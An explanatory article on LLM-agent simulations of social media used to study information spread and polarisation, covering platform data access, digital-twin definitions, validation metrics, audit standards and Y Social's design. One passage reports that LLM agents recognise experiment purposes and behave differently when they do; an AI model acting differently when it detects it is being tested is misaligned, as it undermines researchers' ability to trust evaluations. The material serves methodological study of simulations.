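# Simulated social media platforms with LLM agents as digital twins for studying information spread and polarisation

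## Why researchers build artificial social media platforms

A simulated social media platform is a program that reproduces the main functions of a site such as X or Reddit, with software users in place of people. It has accounts, posts, replies, reposts and follower ties, and a recommender system that selects and orders the posts in each user's feed. In recent versions, each simulated user is an agent whose posts and actions are generated by a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program that has learned the statistical patterns of a huge body of text and can produce new text that follows them.

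Researchers use artificial social media platforms to study how information spreads and how a population polarises, or divides into opposed opinion groups. They often call these platforms "digital twins" of real ones, but most social media simulations do not meet the stricter definition used in engineering, where the term comes from.

The main reason to build an artificial social media platform is that it lets researchers outside the social media companies do work they cannot do on real platforms. For most purposes, data from real users is better, and there is far more of it than any simulation produces.

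### Access to real platforms

For some years researchers could easily get data from social media platforms. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) dates this "golden age" from about 2010, when many platforms opened an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request data in bulk. Twitter's was free and had a special track for academics. Facebook restricted its API in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over harvested user data. In 2023 Twitter (now X) ended free access and set prices that ran from $100 a month for 10,000 tweets to $5,000 a month for a million. At the higher price, collecting ten million tweets would take ten months and cost $50,000. Reddit introduced similar restrictions, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool researchers had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The paper attributes this loss of access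 partly to LLMs, because companies became more careful about giving away user posts once those posts were valuable as training text.

As a result, outsiders struggle to check what companies say about their own services. For example, in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to establish independently whether default time limits and other new protections for teenagers work.

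The European Union has tried to restore researchers' access to platform data by law. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to platforms that reach about a tenth of the EU population each month. Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask a platform for data that are already public. Under Article 40(4), "vetted" researchers can obtain non-public data once a national regulator has approved them. Both routes cover only research on systemic risks to the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. The penalties for breaches are heavy, at least on paper. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, gives the maximum fine as 6% of worldwide annual turnover and notes that the European Commission extended the regime to Reddit in August 2026.

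When researchers apply for public data, the companies themselves screen the applicants. Mimizuka and colleagues surveyed 180 researchers and then interviewed 19 between October 2024 and February 2025. X had accepted nine of 31 applications and denied nine. TikTok had accepted none of 21 and denied ten. Meta's Content Library, which offers Facebook and Instagram data, had accepted six of 19. Most of the other applicants were still waiting. The respondents were volunteers and the numbers are small, so the exact rates mean little, but the interviews suggest that researchers still had problems after approval. One researcher counted 12 videos on a politician's TikTok profile for a single month, but the interface returned ten, then nine on a second try.

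Access to non-public data has been slower still. The Commission adopted the detailed procedure in July 2025, and the application portal opened on 28 October (European Commission, 2025, guidance for researchers). One team applied for TikTok data that day, but the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don’t succeed*, 2026). Ireland matters because many companies have their European seat there. Its regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), said it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then under the regime. Regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission. As of mid-September, they had still approved none, according to Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, which reports on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of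 the German research institute GESIS.

Even with better access to data, researchers could not tell from a record of posts and shares whether users mostly share posts they agree with because they prefer them or because the recommender system showed them little else. In *Y Social*, the paper that introduced one of the first LLM-driven platforms, Rossetti, Stella and colleagues (2024) give this as a main reason for simulation. They argue that studies of real data cannot explicitly account for the "invisible" hand of the feed algorithm and often rely on limited samples that do not follow users over time.

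To separate preference from exposure cleanly, researchers need an experiment that gives different feeds to comparable groups of users. Companies constantly run such tests on their own products, but outsiders seldom can, because Article 40 gives them a right to data but not to alter a feed. The best-known exception, Meta's collaboration with academics around the 2020 US election, depended on the company's consent. Michael Wagner, the project's observer, called this arrangement "independence by permission". Mimizuka and colleagues found no later project on comparable terms.

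### Agent-based models and what an LLM adds

Long before LLMs existed, social scientists used agent-based models to study populations they could not experiment on. In these models, many simulated individuals follow rules, and the researcher studies the pattern they produce together. The classic example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from around 1970. Agents from two groups are placed on a board like a chessboard, with some squares left empty. An agent moves to an empty square whenever fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours belong to its own group. No agent needs to be in a majority, yet after enough moves the agents end up in large blocks of one group or the other. This segregation is an emergent pattern, because it arises from the agents' interaction and is not written into the rules. If Schelling had started with the two groups on opposite halves of the board, the segregation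 would have been an imposed pattern, and researchers would have learned nothing from it.

Opinion models typically represent an agent's opinion as a number, perhaps between 0 and 1. When two agents meet, their numbers move closer together only if they were already close. This rule can split a population into camps. But the agents exchange only numbers, so the model cannot represent an insult, a joke or a misleading headline. As Rossetti and colleagues point out, many studies of this kind explain online polarisation without including any feature of an online platform.

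An LLM lets the agents read and write. The researcher gives each agent a profile, a short description that might include age, political leaning, interests and personality. On the agent's turn, the program sends the LLM this profile, some posts from the agent's feed and often a summary of the agent's earlier actions. The LLM responds with a new post, a reply, a repost or no action. The program stores the response, and any new text can then appear in other agents' feeds. Researchers can therefore study how a post's wording affects its spread and measure properties such as the toxicity of a discussion, which they could not do when agents exchanged numbers.

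An LLM agent's behaviour is harder to inspect and change than Schelling's rule, which anyone can read and adjust, for example by raising the threshold from a third to a half. An LLM has no written rule for reposting. Its behaviour comes from its training text, and Barolo (2026) warns in *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide for researchers, that whatever is over-represented in that text will be over-represented in the output. The further training that turns a raw model into a polite assistant may also affect how agents behave. Rossetti and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLM agents were more respectful and less toxic than real social media users, which is a drawback when studying hostility between political camps.

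### Digital models, digital shadows and digital twins

A digital twin is a computer replica of a particular real system, fitted to data from that system and used to test what would happen to it. A simulation of microblogging in general may be a useful agent-based model, but it is not a digital twin because it isn't fitted to a particular site.

Engineers often apply a narrower test. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, found that different disciplines were using the term differently, and sorted the literature into three categories. What separates the categories is whether data flow automatically between the real system and its replica, and in which direction. Pfeiffer, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate the scheme with cars:

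- A **digital model** has no automatic data flow in either direction. A designer's computer drawing of a car stays as it is whatever happens to the car.
- A **digital shadow** receives data automatically from the real system, as a dashboard display follows a car's speed and mileage.
- A **digital twin** also sends data back automatically, so that a change in the replica brings about a change in the real system.

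By this standard, Kritzinger and colleagues found few publications about true twins and more about models and shadows. Researchers still use the term loosely. For example, *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) uses the word "twin", although it acknowledges that its replica is very unlikely to control the system it copies because of cybersecurity concerns.

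In a typical academic simulation of a social platform, researchers use an old data set to set the number of agents, their profiles and their posting rates, then run the program. After that, no data passes between the simulation and the platform in either direction. Under the strict test this is a digital model, however closely its output resembles the original. Loading fresh data by hand every month would not change that, since *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) puts manually updated replicas in the same category. A digital shadow would need a live supply of data, which the companies have closed off or charge for, and a digital twin would need the power to change the platform, which only its owner has. Rossetti and colleagues present their own platform as a digital twin in the broader sense, and in the same paper describe the field as "still far from creating a social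 platform digital twin".

Facebook could go further because it owns its platform. In *WES*, Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020) describe WW, an internal Facebook simulation named as a smaller version of the World Wide Web. Its users are bots, but not LLM agents. Some follow fixed rules, while others learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. WW is distinctive because its bots run on Facebook's own hundreds of millions of lines of code. When one bot sends another a friend request, the request passes through the same back-end software as a real one, but a barrier keeps the bots away from real users.

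One use was to make scamming harder. A scammer bot earned rewards for finding suitable victims, which were played by rule-following bots. An adjustable layer between the bots and the platform, called the "mechanism", let engineers imitate a proposed change, such as a new privacy restriction, without changing the platform's code. A search program then tried many versions of this layer to find one that would hinder scammers while barely affecting ordinary users.

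Whether WW passes the strict test for a digital twin depends on how much of its return flow to Facebook ran without human approval, and the descriptions cited here give no figure. Data certainly flowed in the other direction, since the simulation ran on Facebook's constantly changing code and read-only bots could read the real social network. In the 2020 design, the simulation recommended changes and a developer decided whether to adopt them, which makes WW a digital shadow. Meta's *A Facebook-scale simulator to detect harmful behaviors* (2020) also placed the project in a "research-only stage". A year later, *Facebook's Cyber-Cyber and Cyber-Physical Digital Twins* (Ahlgren, Bojarczuk and colleagues, 2021) used the word "twin" because such a simulation both draws on the behaviour of the software it copies and informs it. *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins*, another account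 of WW, describes a deployed system running alongside Facebook and a general movement from manual to automated decisions. WW is still much nearer to a strict twin than anything an outside researcher could build.

WW also shows that a simulation can have a realistic platform without realistic users. In the 2020 paper, Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish "platform realism", the degree to which a simulation uses the real platform, from "end user realism", the degree to which its interactions mimic those of real people. Engineers could catch some faults in Facebook's Messenger service by having bots message each other and watching for a drop in the number of messages sent, and the content of the messages hardly mattered. Academic researchers, by contrast, do not have the company's code and their questions are about people, so they depend heavily on end user realism.

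### Substitute data and the laboratory

Supporters say these replicas can supply data where real data are missing, with a complete record of every post, view and tie, and without any company's permission. They also say a simulation can serve as a laboratory, where a researcher changes the feed or removes a group of accounts and observes the effects. Rossetti and colleagues make both claims, but they are somewhat cautious about the data, which they describe as a complementary source, and say that digital twins "cannot substitute data-driven studies". They are more ambitious about the laboratory, which they hope will test what-if scenarios and inform policy makers.

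Using a simulation as a laboratory requires more than using it as a source of data. Suppose that on a real platform half the posts in users' feeds agree with their politics, and that users repost 5 of every 100 posts they see. One simulation reproduces that figure with agents that repost 5% of whatever they see, and another with agents that repost 10% of the posts they agree with and none of the rest. Someone who needs only a realistic total of reposts can use either. But if the feed changes so that 90% of posts agree with the reader, the first simulation still gives 5 reposts per 100 posts, while the second gives 9. Matching the real repost rate under the old feed therefore doesn't show which simulation, if either, correctly predicts the effect of the new one.

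In symbols, let *R* be some outcome on the real platform and *S* the same outcome in the simulation, under an existing feed A or an altered feed B. Substitute data for the existing platform require *S*(A) ≈ *R*(A). A laboratory requires *S*(B) − *S*(A) ≈ *R*(B) − *R*(A): the simulation has to respond to the change as people would. (A simulation could in principle get the difference right and both levels wrong, if the errors happened to cancel, but it would be rash to count on that.)

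LLM agents may be weakest at simulating how people would respond to a feed that no platform has ever used. Barolo lists what-if scenarios among the tasks on which LLMs struggle when the scenario differs substantially from the examples in their training text, and an untried feed quite likely does. Owning the platform does not remove the difficulty. Ahlgren and colleagues had Facebook's real code to work with in 2020, but their list of open problems still included how to predict real-world properties from a simulation and how to establish that a change that helps the bots would help people.

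The two claims also need different evidence. Records of what real users did can show whether a simulation matches a platform under the feed in use at the time. They provide much less evidence about a feed that nobody has tried. Testing that prediction directly requires changing the feed for real people and measuring what they do, and companies rarely let outsiders run that experiment.

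## How a simulation is compared with a real platform

Researchers compare a simulated platform with a real one using two logs, one of what the agents did and one of what real users did. Each log records who posted, who replied, who reposted what, and when. Researchers calculate the same set of numbers from both logs and measure how far apart they are. The arithmetic is mostly easy, but deciding which numbers matter and what a match on one of them proves is harder.

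### Activity and spread

The most basic measure is the average number of posts per user over some period, but two platforms with the same average can have very different patterns of activity. Suppose each has 1,000 users who write 10,000 posts in a month, an average of 10 per user. On the first platform, every user writes exactly 10. On the second, ten users write 400 each and the other 990 write about six each. The top 1% of users therefore write 1% of the posts on the first platform and 40% on the second. Real platforms are much more like the second, because their activity has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few users account for a large share of the total. Any comparison should therefore include the top 1%'s share of posts as well as the average.

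Researchers count each user's reactions (such as likes), hashtags and mentions of other accounts in the same way. Counting them per post also helps. Suppose a real user writes 20 posts with 10 hashtags, and the matching agent writes 40 posts with 20 hashtags. The agent's hashtag total is double the user's, but both use one hashtag for every two posts, so only the posting rate is wrong.

The usual measure of discussion is thread length, meaning the number of comments per post. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, studied a technology forum on Voat, a site built much like Reddit. An average 30-day sample contained about 618 posts and 665 comments, or 1.07 comments per post. That average could describe a forum where nearly every post gets one comment, or one where most posts get none and a few start long threads.

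When users repost a message, the reposts form a cascade, a tree that grows from the original post. Its size is the number of posts in the tree, its depth is the longest chain of reposts, and its breadth is the largest number of reposts at any one step from the original. Suppose ten people repost a message. If all ten take it directly from the author, the cascade has size 11, depth 1 and breadth 10. If each takes it from the person before, the size is still 11, but the depth is 10 and the breadth 1. A comparison of sizes alone would treat a celebrity's announcement and a rumour passing from friend to friend as the same thing. (Depth is partly an estimate even for real tweets. Twitter's interface linked a retweet to the original tweet, not to the retweet where the user had found it, so researchers have to infer the path from follower ties.)

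### Ties and opinions

Homophily is the tendency of connected users to resemble each other. If every user has an opinion on a numerical scale, researchers can measure homophily as the correlation between the opinions at the two ends of each tie:

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)(*x*ⱼ − *m*) / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)²

Here *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the opinions of two connected users, both sums run over every tie counted once in each direction, and *m* is the average of *x*ᵢ over the same list. Suppose opinions are either −1 or +1 and there are ten ties. Four connect users who are both at −1, four connect users who are both at +1, and two connect users with opposite opinions. Then *m* is 0, each tie between users who agree counts +1, each tie between users who disagree counts −1, and *r* = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A value near 0 would mean that connected users agree no more than unconnected users do.

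The share of ties that agree is a misleading measure of homophily because some pairs agree by chance. If 90% of users hold one opinion and 10% hold another, about 82% of randomly chosen pairs agree (0.9² + 0.1²). The correlation corrects for this. For groups instead of numerical opinions, *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) makes a similar correction by dividing the observed share of comments from one group to another by the share expected under random mixing. With two groups of ten agents, random mixing would put about 24% of all comments inside the first group, so an observed share of 36% gives a ratio of about 1.5.

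A common measure of polarisation is the variance of opinions, the average squared distance from the mean. It measures how widely opinions are spread, which is not quite the same as division into opposed groups. For example, two populations might each have 700 users with opinions on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. In the first, 100 users hold each of the seven opinions. In the second, 350 users are at −2 and 350 are at +2. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, but only the second is divided into two camps.

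The spread of opinions also doesn't show who talks to whom. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports 991 simulations of societies with a hundred LLM agents each, which varied in how much the agents' personalities differed. Societies with more varied personalities had a wider spread of opinions but were less segregated into camps. The uniform societies were therefore less polarised when measured by the variance of opinions, but more polarised when measured by how seldom agents with different views interacted, because they had turned into echo chambers. A claim that a simulation "reproduces polarisation" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the measure.

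### Individual users and whole populations

Some studies try to copy particular people, with one agent for each person. The natural measure for these studies is the mean absolute error, which is the average difference between each agent's value and the real person's, ignoring the sign. If two agents' opinions differ from their users' by 1 and 3 points, the mean absolute error is 2.

In other studies, only the population as a whole has to match the real platform. These studies can use the earth mover's distance, which treats each distribution as heaps of earth and measures the least average distance the earth must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example of the 700 users, turning the even spread into two camps with the least movement means moving the users at −3 and −1 to −2, those at +1 and +3 to +2, and half of those at 0 to each side. That takes 600 steps, or about 0.86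 points per user. The earth mover's distance therefore detects a difference that the mean and variance do not.

A simulation can match the distribution of opinions perfectly without getting a single person right. Suppose one real user stands at −2 and another at +2, while their agents stand at +2 and −2. The earth mover's distance is 0, because the simulation also has one user at each position, but the mean absolute error is 4 points, because each agent is 4 points away from its user. If every agent matches its user, the distributions match too.

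Researchers also need something to compare an error with. If 90 of 100 users have an opinion score of 0 and the other ten have +3, a program that predicts 0 for everyone has a mean absolute error of only 0.3, even though it misses the minority entirely. Across ten 30-day samples of the Voat forum, the number of users ranged from 385 to 721, so a simulation that misses the average by 50 users may be no further off than an ordinary month. To tell an error from chance, researchers need to compare repeated runs of the simulation with several periods of real data.

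### Calibration and validation

Researchers calibrate a simulation by setting its parameters from observed data before it runs, then validate it by comparing its output with observed data they didn't use for calibration. Tomašević and colleagues used ten 30-day samples of the Voat forum to set the population's size and growth, the likelihood of posting and replying, and limits on each agent's activity. They then compared the simulation's output with 30 other samples from the same forum.

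Using separate samples is good practice, but a match can still be meaningless. If a researcher gives a simulation 576 users because a real forum averaged 576 a month, the simulation's user count will also roughly match other months on that forum, whatever the agents write, provided the forum stays stable. To validate the agents, the researcher has to test a quantity that the settings don't determine.

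The same caution applies to unequal activity. Tomašević and colleagues gave each agent a budget of one to ten actions per round, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, so that most agents could do little and a few could do a lot. The small group of very active agents was therefore built into the simulation. The length of discussions was less constrained by the setup, and the simulated threads were longer than the real ones. If a quantity that the researcher had set failed to match the real platform, that would be informative too, because it would mean that some other part of the simulation was overriding the setting.

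LLMs add a difficulty that older agent-based models did not have. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) warn in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that an LLM may reproduce historical events from its training text instead of generating them through the agents' interaction. For example, a researcher might set aside posts about an old election for validation when the LLM's training text already included news reports of the result.

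### Believable text, matching patterns and correct predictions

Researchers who call a simulation "realistic" may be using any of three standards. The easiest to meet is believable text, which is tested by having a person or another LLM read some simulated posts and judge whether a human could have written them. Producing fluent text is what LLMs do best, and people without training are poor at recognising LLM-written text. Larooij and Törnberg add that such a test can fairly easily be designed so that weak simulations pass, for example by showing judges a single text instead of a real and a simulated one side by side.

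Operational validity is more demanding. In simulations of social platforms, it usually means that aggregate patterns, such as posting rates, cascades or the distribution of opinions, match the observed ones. Larooij and Törnberg use a stricter definition from the simulation literature, which calls for "the accuracy required for the model's intended purpose". They complain that many researchers build a platform to study feed algorithms and then check whether the posts are worded like real ones. Unless the algorithm responds to wording, that check has little to do with the purpose. The timing of users' reactions to one another, and how those reactions affect what the algorithm shows, matter far more.

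The standard for using a simulation as a laboratory is predictive validity, meaning that the simulation correctly predicts the effect of a change. If the real and simulated feeds change by different amounts, the researcher has to divide each effect by the size of the change that produced it before comparing the effects.

Forecasting is a different task, although people also call it prediction. A forecaster predicts what users will do next month if the platform doesn't change, and could do that well just by assuming people keep their habits.

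### DARPA's SocialSim programme

Some of the strictest forecasting tests came before LLM agents. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a programme to simulate how information spreads and changes online. According to the programme's web page, DARPA's *SocialSim*, the government was relying on small teams of experts to "speculate" about this, with unknown accuracy. The agency hoped simulations would help it analyse disinformation campaigns and get information to people after disasters. One team's award alone was $6.2 million and ran from October 2017 to December 2021, according to UCF's *DARPA SocialSim*, a University of Central Florida project page.

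The teams built their simulations from past records, and evaluators scored the output against what users did in a later period. One challenge concerned GitHub, a site where programmers store code in "repositories", and covered about 3 million users, 30 million actions and 6 million repositories. Blythe, Ferrara and colleagues (2019), in *The DARPA SocialSim Challenge*, tested six models on more than a dozen measures, and no model was best on all. On the number of issues (such as bug reports) per repository, the fit ranged from 0.03 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

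The most successful models overall were very simple. Each agent repeated its user's past habits. If 30% of a user's actions had been in one repository, the agent chose that repository about 30% of the time. Most of the models worked better with one month of past data than with the full record. In a longer paper, *Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem* (2019), the same team attributed part of the success to GitHub users changing their behaviour slowly. The models also kept separate information on each user and did not generalise from one to another.

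A later challenge followed links, software vulnerabilities and the names of malicious programs across GitHub, Reddit and Twitter. According to *Massive Cross-Platform Simulations of Online Social Networks* (Murić, Tregubov and colleagues, 2020), teams received between 19 and 32 months of records, depending on the platform. On the day of the challenge, they got two more weeks of data from just before the test period as a starting point, and then had to simulate the next six weeks. The evaluators measured how often users shared an item, how many different users shared it, how fast it spread and for how long.

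Murić and colleagues also tested a deliberately crude baseline, which replayed old events in random order. It scored zero on every measure of how information spread within communities, but it did fairly well on measures of bursts, the sudden jumps in activity. The team's best model extended a basic simulation with machine learning, which predicted what each agent would comment on or retweet, and with bursts copied from the training data. Together these additions improved the timing of shares, but replaying old bursts did not make the simulated bursts more realistic. The team concluded that bursts are hard to predict without outside signals, such as news.

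When activity comes in bursts, a sensible-looking error measure can also favour the less useful forecast. Suppose users write 10, 10, 100, 10 and 10 posts in five successive hours. A forecast that puts the jump one hour late is wrong by 90 posts in two of the hours, which gives a mean absolute error of 36. A forecast of 10 posts in every hour misses the jump but has an error of only 18. The late forecast is surely more useful to someone trying to detect a campaign.

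SocialSim set a useful precedent by comparing simulations with simple baselines. LLM simulations should have to beat the same baselines before anyone gives their agents much credit. However, the SocialSim challenges tested forecasts rather than predictive validity.

### How researchers check LLM simulations

Most early LLM simulations were not tested this strictly. Larooij and Törnberg searched the literature in March 2025 and found 35 studies in which several LLM agents interacted and were meant to represent human behaviour. Some simulated social media, and others simulated wars, economic games or small towns. The review classifies each study's checks as main or supporting methods, and a study could have more than one of each.

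| How the study checked its simulation | Main method | Supporting method |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement by people or by an LLM | 12 studies | 2 studies |
| Resemblance to well-known social patterns | 14 studies | 6 studies |
| Comparison with data from real people | 12 studies | 4 studies |

Few studies relied mainly on comparison with earlier models or on tests of internal consistency. Of the 35 studies, 15 used only subjective checks, and in 22 the main checks were all subjective. Resemblance to a known pattern often counts as subjective because many researchers simply argued that their results looked like, for example, conformity or an echo chamber. Some asked an LLM to judge the realism of LLM agents, which Larooij and Törnberg regard as self-evidently problematic.

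The review also found that most studies reported a single run. LLM output varies by chance, so a second run might have ended differently. None of the studies varied its settings systematically enough to show which settings the results depended on. Part of the reason is that LLM agents need far more computing power than rule-following ones. The published version of the review appeared in November 2025 under a title that states its conclusion, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

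### Proposed standards: PIMMUR and EASE

Zhou and colleagues later carried out a much larger audit. The September 2026 version of their paper, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), covers 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. PIMMUR, also written PIM-MUR, stands for six principles that they think a simulation should satisfy before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about human society. The table gives the percentage of studies that met each principle, excluding those that did not report enough to judge.

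| Principle | What it requires | All studies | Studies of opinion and information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or ways of thinking | 85.4% | 81.6% |
| Interaction | Agents react to each other, not to statistics supplied by the researcher | 92.6% | 99.5% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions do not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% | 47.4% |
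| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7% | 30.4% |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with real human data, not only with a theory | 36.1% | 42.2% |

Only 14 studies met all six principles. Minimal control affects whether a pattern is imposed or emergent. In one earlier study of fake news, the researchers had told their agents to show confirmation bias, favouring information that fitted their existing beliefs. When Zhou and colleagues reran the simulation without that instruction, the average share of agents who believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%. The instruction had produced much of the reported effect, though evidently not all of it.

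Zhou and colleagues tested unawareness by showing six recent LLMs the instructions from each study and asking what the experiment was about. The LLMs answered correctly 65.2% of the time. In a pilot review of 39 papers, older LLMs had answered correctly 50.8% of the time, so the problem may grow as models improve. There is also some evidence that LLMs behave differently when they recognise an experiment. In a simulation of friends and enemies, agents cited the relevant psychological theory in their reasoning. After a redesign that made the purpose less obvious, the proportion of relationships that fitted the theory fell from 61% to 34%. Some of this fall may have happened because the redesign also stopped telling agents who was friends with whom.

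A result can still hold when a study breaks a principle. Zhou and colleagues also repeated a study of how friendship networks grow. The original agents saw little more than each other's names and numbers of friends, whereas the agents in the new version got to know each other by talking. Both versions produced a heavy-tailed distribution of the number of friends per agent, with no statistically detectable difference in its shape.

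Even when a simulation meets a principle such as giving agents varied profiles, much of the agents' behaviour may depend on the LLM that runs them. Roytburg and Ippolito built their simulated network on the PIMMUR principles, gave their agents varied profiles and ran them on different LLMs. In the runs that mixed four LLMs, the choice of LLM explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments an agent's posts received, while the profile explained only 5.6%.

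Another proposal, EASE, covers how researchers organise and report a simulation. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) argue that most simulators mix their parts together, so nobody can tell which part caused a result. EASE separates the environment (including the feed), the agents, the simulation engine that controls which agents act when, and the evaluation, so that researchers can change one part and hold the others fixed. Before each study, researchers also write down their question, hypotheses and predictions, and specify what would count as evidence. The team's open-source program, SiliSocS, saves the settings, random seeds and event logs of each run so that others can repeat it.

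These records make a simulation easier to check, but a repeatable simulation can still misrepresent how people behave. The records are most useful for finding out what a result depends on. Sarangi and colleagues tested why LLM agents write so much alike. The stronger of two LLMs produced more varied posts. Richer profiles made agents' views more diverse but barely changed the variety of their wording. Rephrasing the instruction to act affected differences between agents more than the choice of LLM did.

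## Y Social: how an LLM-driven platform works

Y Social is a useful example of how these platforms work because Rossetti and colleagues designed it as general software, and other teams have since built their own experiments on it. It imitates a microblogging site such as X, Mastodon or Bluesky.

### The server, the client and the LLM

The software has three parts: a server, a client and an LLM service. The server is the platform itself. It stores accounts, posts, reactions and ties in a database, and accepts a fixed set of requests, such as storing a new post or returning posts for an agent to read. The client runs the agents. It keeps the simulated clock, picks which agents will be active and sends their requests to the server. Whenever an agent has to choose or write something, the client sends instructions to the LLM service and uses the answer.

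Because the parts are separate, researchers can swap one LLM for another without altering the platform, or change the feed without altering the agents. They can also give different agents different recommenders within one simulation. The YSocial documentation page *Modeling Choices* suggests this for A/B tests, in which two groups receive different versions of a feature. But agents with the old feed read posts written by agents with the new one, so the change can affect both groups. Running a separate simulation for each feed avoids this but takes more computing.

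### Profiles and actions

Each agent has a profile with an age, an education level, one or more languages, a political leaning, a list of interests and five personality traits. The traits are the "Big Five" from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait has only two possible values (an agent is either outgoing or reserved, for example), which allows 2⁵ = 32 personalities. In a population of 2,000 agents, about 60 would share each personality if the values were spread evenly.

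The client turns the profile into a few sentences and puts them before every instruction to the LLM. YSocial's *LLM Agents*, another documentation page, gives examples that state the agent's age, leaning, interests, traits and education. The examples also instruct the LLM to stay in character, not refuse, not describe the profile in the text and write no more than 200 characters. The profile does not state how often the agent posts, so an outgoing agent may write differently from a reserved one, but its profile does not give it more turns.

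Agents can do the following:

- publish a post
- comment on another agent's post
- reply to a post that mentions them
- publish a news article, taken from a real website's list of headlines, with a remark of their own
- share news that another agent has published
- like or dislike a post
- follow or unfollow another agent

According to the documentation, agents can share news but not ordinary posts. A rumour that an agent makes up can therefore spread through comments and mentions, but not through a cascade of reposts as it could on X. On Bluesky, reposts made up 27% of all posts in a data set collected from about four million accounts (Failla and Rossetti, 2024, *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight*).

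### How the platform chooses posts and contacts

When an agent reads its feed, the server returns a fixed number of posts. The 2024 version has five ways to select them:

- **Random.** The agent gets a random sample of recent posts.
- **Newest first.** The agent gets the latest posts on the whole platform.
- **Popular.** The server ranks recent posts by the reactions they have received.
- **Followed accounts.** Most posts come from accounts the agent follows, and the researcher sets what share comes from elsewhere.
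- **Popular posts from followed accounts.** This works like the previous option, but ranks the posts by reactions.

The documentation defines popularity as the sum of a post's likes and dislikes. Read literally, this means a post with 20 dislikes ranks as high as one with 20 likes, which would reward provocative posts.

Five more recommenders suggest accounts to follow. One picks candidates at random, and the other four use standard scores from network science, which can rank the same candidates very differently. Suppose an agent, Ana, has five contacts. Ben has four contacts and shares two of them with Ana, and each of those two has five contacts. Cleo has 200 contacts and shares three of them with Ana, and each of those three has 1,000 contacts.

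| Recommender | Score | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | Number of shared contacts | 2 | 3 |
| Jaccard | Shared contacts divided by all the contacts that either has | 0.29 | 0.015 |
| Adamic–Adar | Sum of 1/ln(*k*) over shared contacts, where *k* is the number of contacts each of them has | 1.24 | 0.43 |
| Preferential attachment | Ana's number of contacts times the candidate's | 20 | 1,000 |

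Ben scores higher than Cleo on Jaccard and Adamic–Adar. Cleo's Jaccard score is lower because she has so many contacts that Ana does not share, and Adamic–Adar gives little weight to a shared contact whom everybody knows. Cleo scores much higher on preferential attachment. Ana's number of contacts is the same in every comparison, so in practice the server offers her the best-connected accounts. Those accounts gain followers, and the server then offers them to even more agents.

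Researchers can also bias the suggestions towards agents with the same political leaning. If they do, any homophily in the resulting network results at least partly from that setting.

### One simulated hour

The simulation runs in one-hour rounds. The agent and numbers in this example are invented, but the steps follow Y Social's design.

Suppose the platform has 1,000 agents and the settings make 5% of them active between six and seven in the evening. The client picks 50 agents. One is Marta, who is 42, left-leaning, university-educated and interested in climate and public transport. She is curious, organised, reserved, critical and calm.

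To get an action for Marta, the client first sends the LLM her profile and a short list of actions, with the instruction "Select randomly a word from the following list and write it." The LLM returns the word for commenting. The client then requests posts from the server, which applies Marta's recommender and returns five: three from accounts she follows and two from strangers, ranked by popularity. One of them, by an agent called Luca, calls for free buses.

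Next, the client sends Luca's post to the LLM, along with any comments already under it and instructions for writing a new one. The LLM must be consistent with Marta's personality, avoid excessive politeness and contribute something to the conversation. It may also be emotional, "even controversial and provocative", and tag the post's author. The LLM writes, "@luca free buses are no use to anyone if they only come once an hour #transport".

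The program searches this text for words that begin with @ or #. It records a mention of Luca and the hashtag "transport", and the server stores the comment under the original post. In a later round when Luca is active, the client can retrieve the mention and have him reply, so one comment may start a longer exchange.

Marta can also react to what she reads. The LLM receives the text of a post and returns YES for a like, NO for a dislike or NEUTRAL for no reaction. A similar prompt determines whether she follows or unfollows the author. She can also gain contacts by choosing the follow action and picking someone from the follow recommender's list.

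The client repeats this for the other 49 agents, then moves the clock forward an hour. The new posts, reactions and ties can now affect what every agent sees.

### Choosing an action "randomly"

The instruction to choose a word randomly is an odd feature of the design. According to YSocial, it avoids fixed probabilities for the actions and makes the content more diverse. But an LLM is not a random number generator, so it won't necessarily choose each of three listed actions a third of the time. Its choices may depend on the order of the list, the words themselves or the profile that precedes them, and may differ between LLMs. With fixed probabilities, a researcher would know how likely each action is, but here the researcher has to count the resulting actions to find out.

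A random choice is also a poor model of why people act. People usually comment on a post after reading it and finding something to say. Marta's choice to comment came before she had seen any posts, so it would have been the same whether the server returned five dull posts or five infuriating ones.

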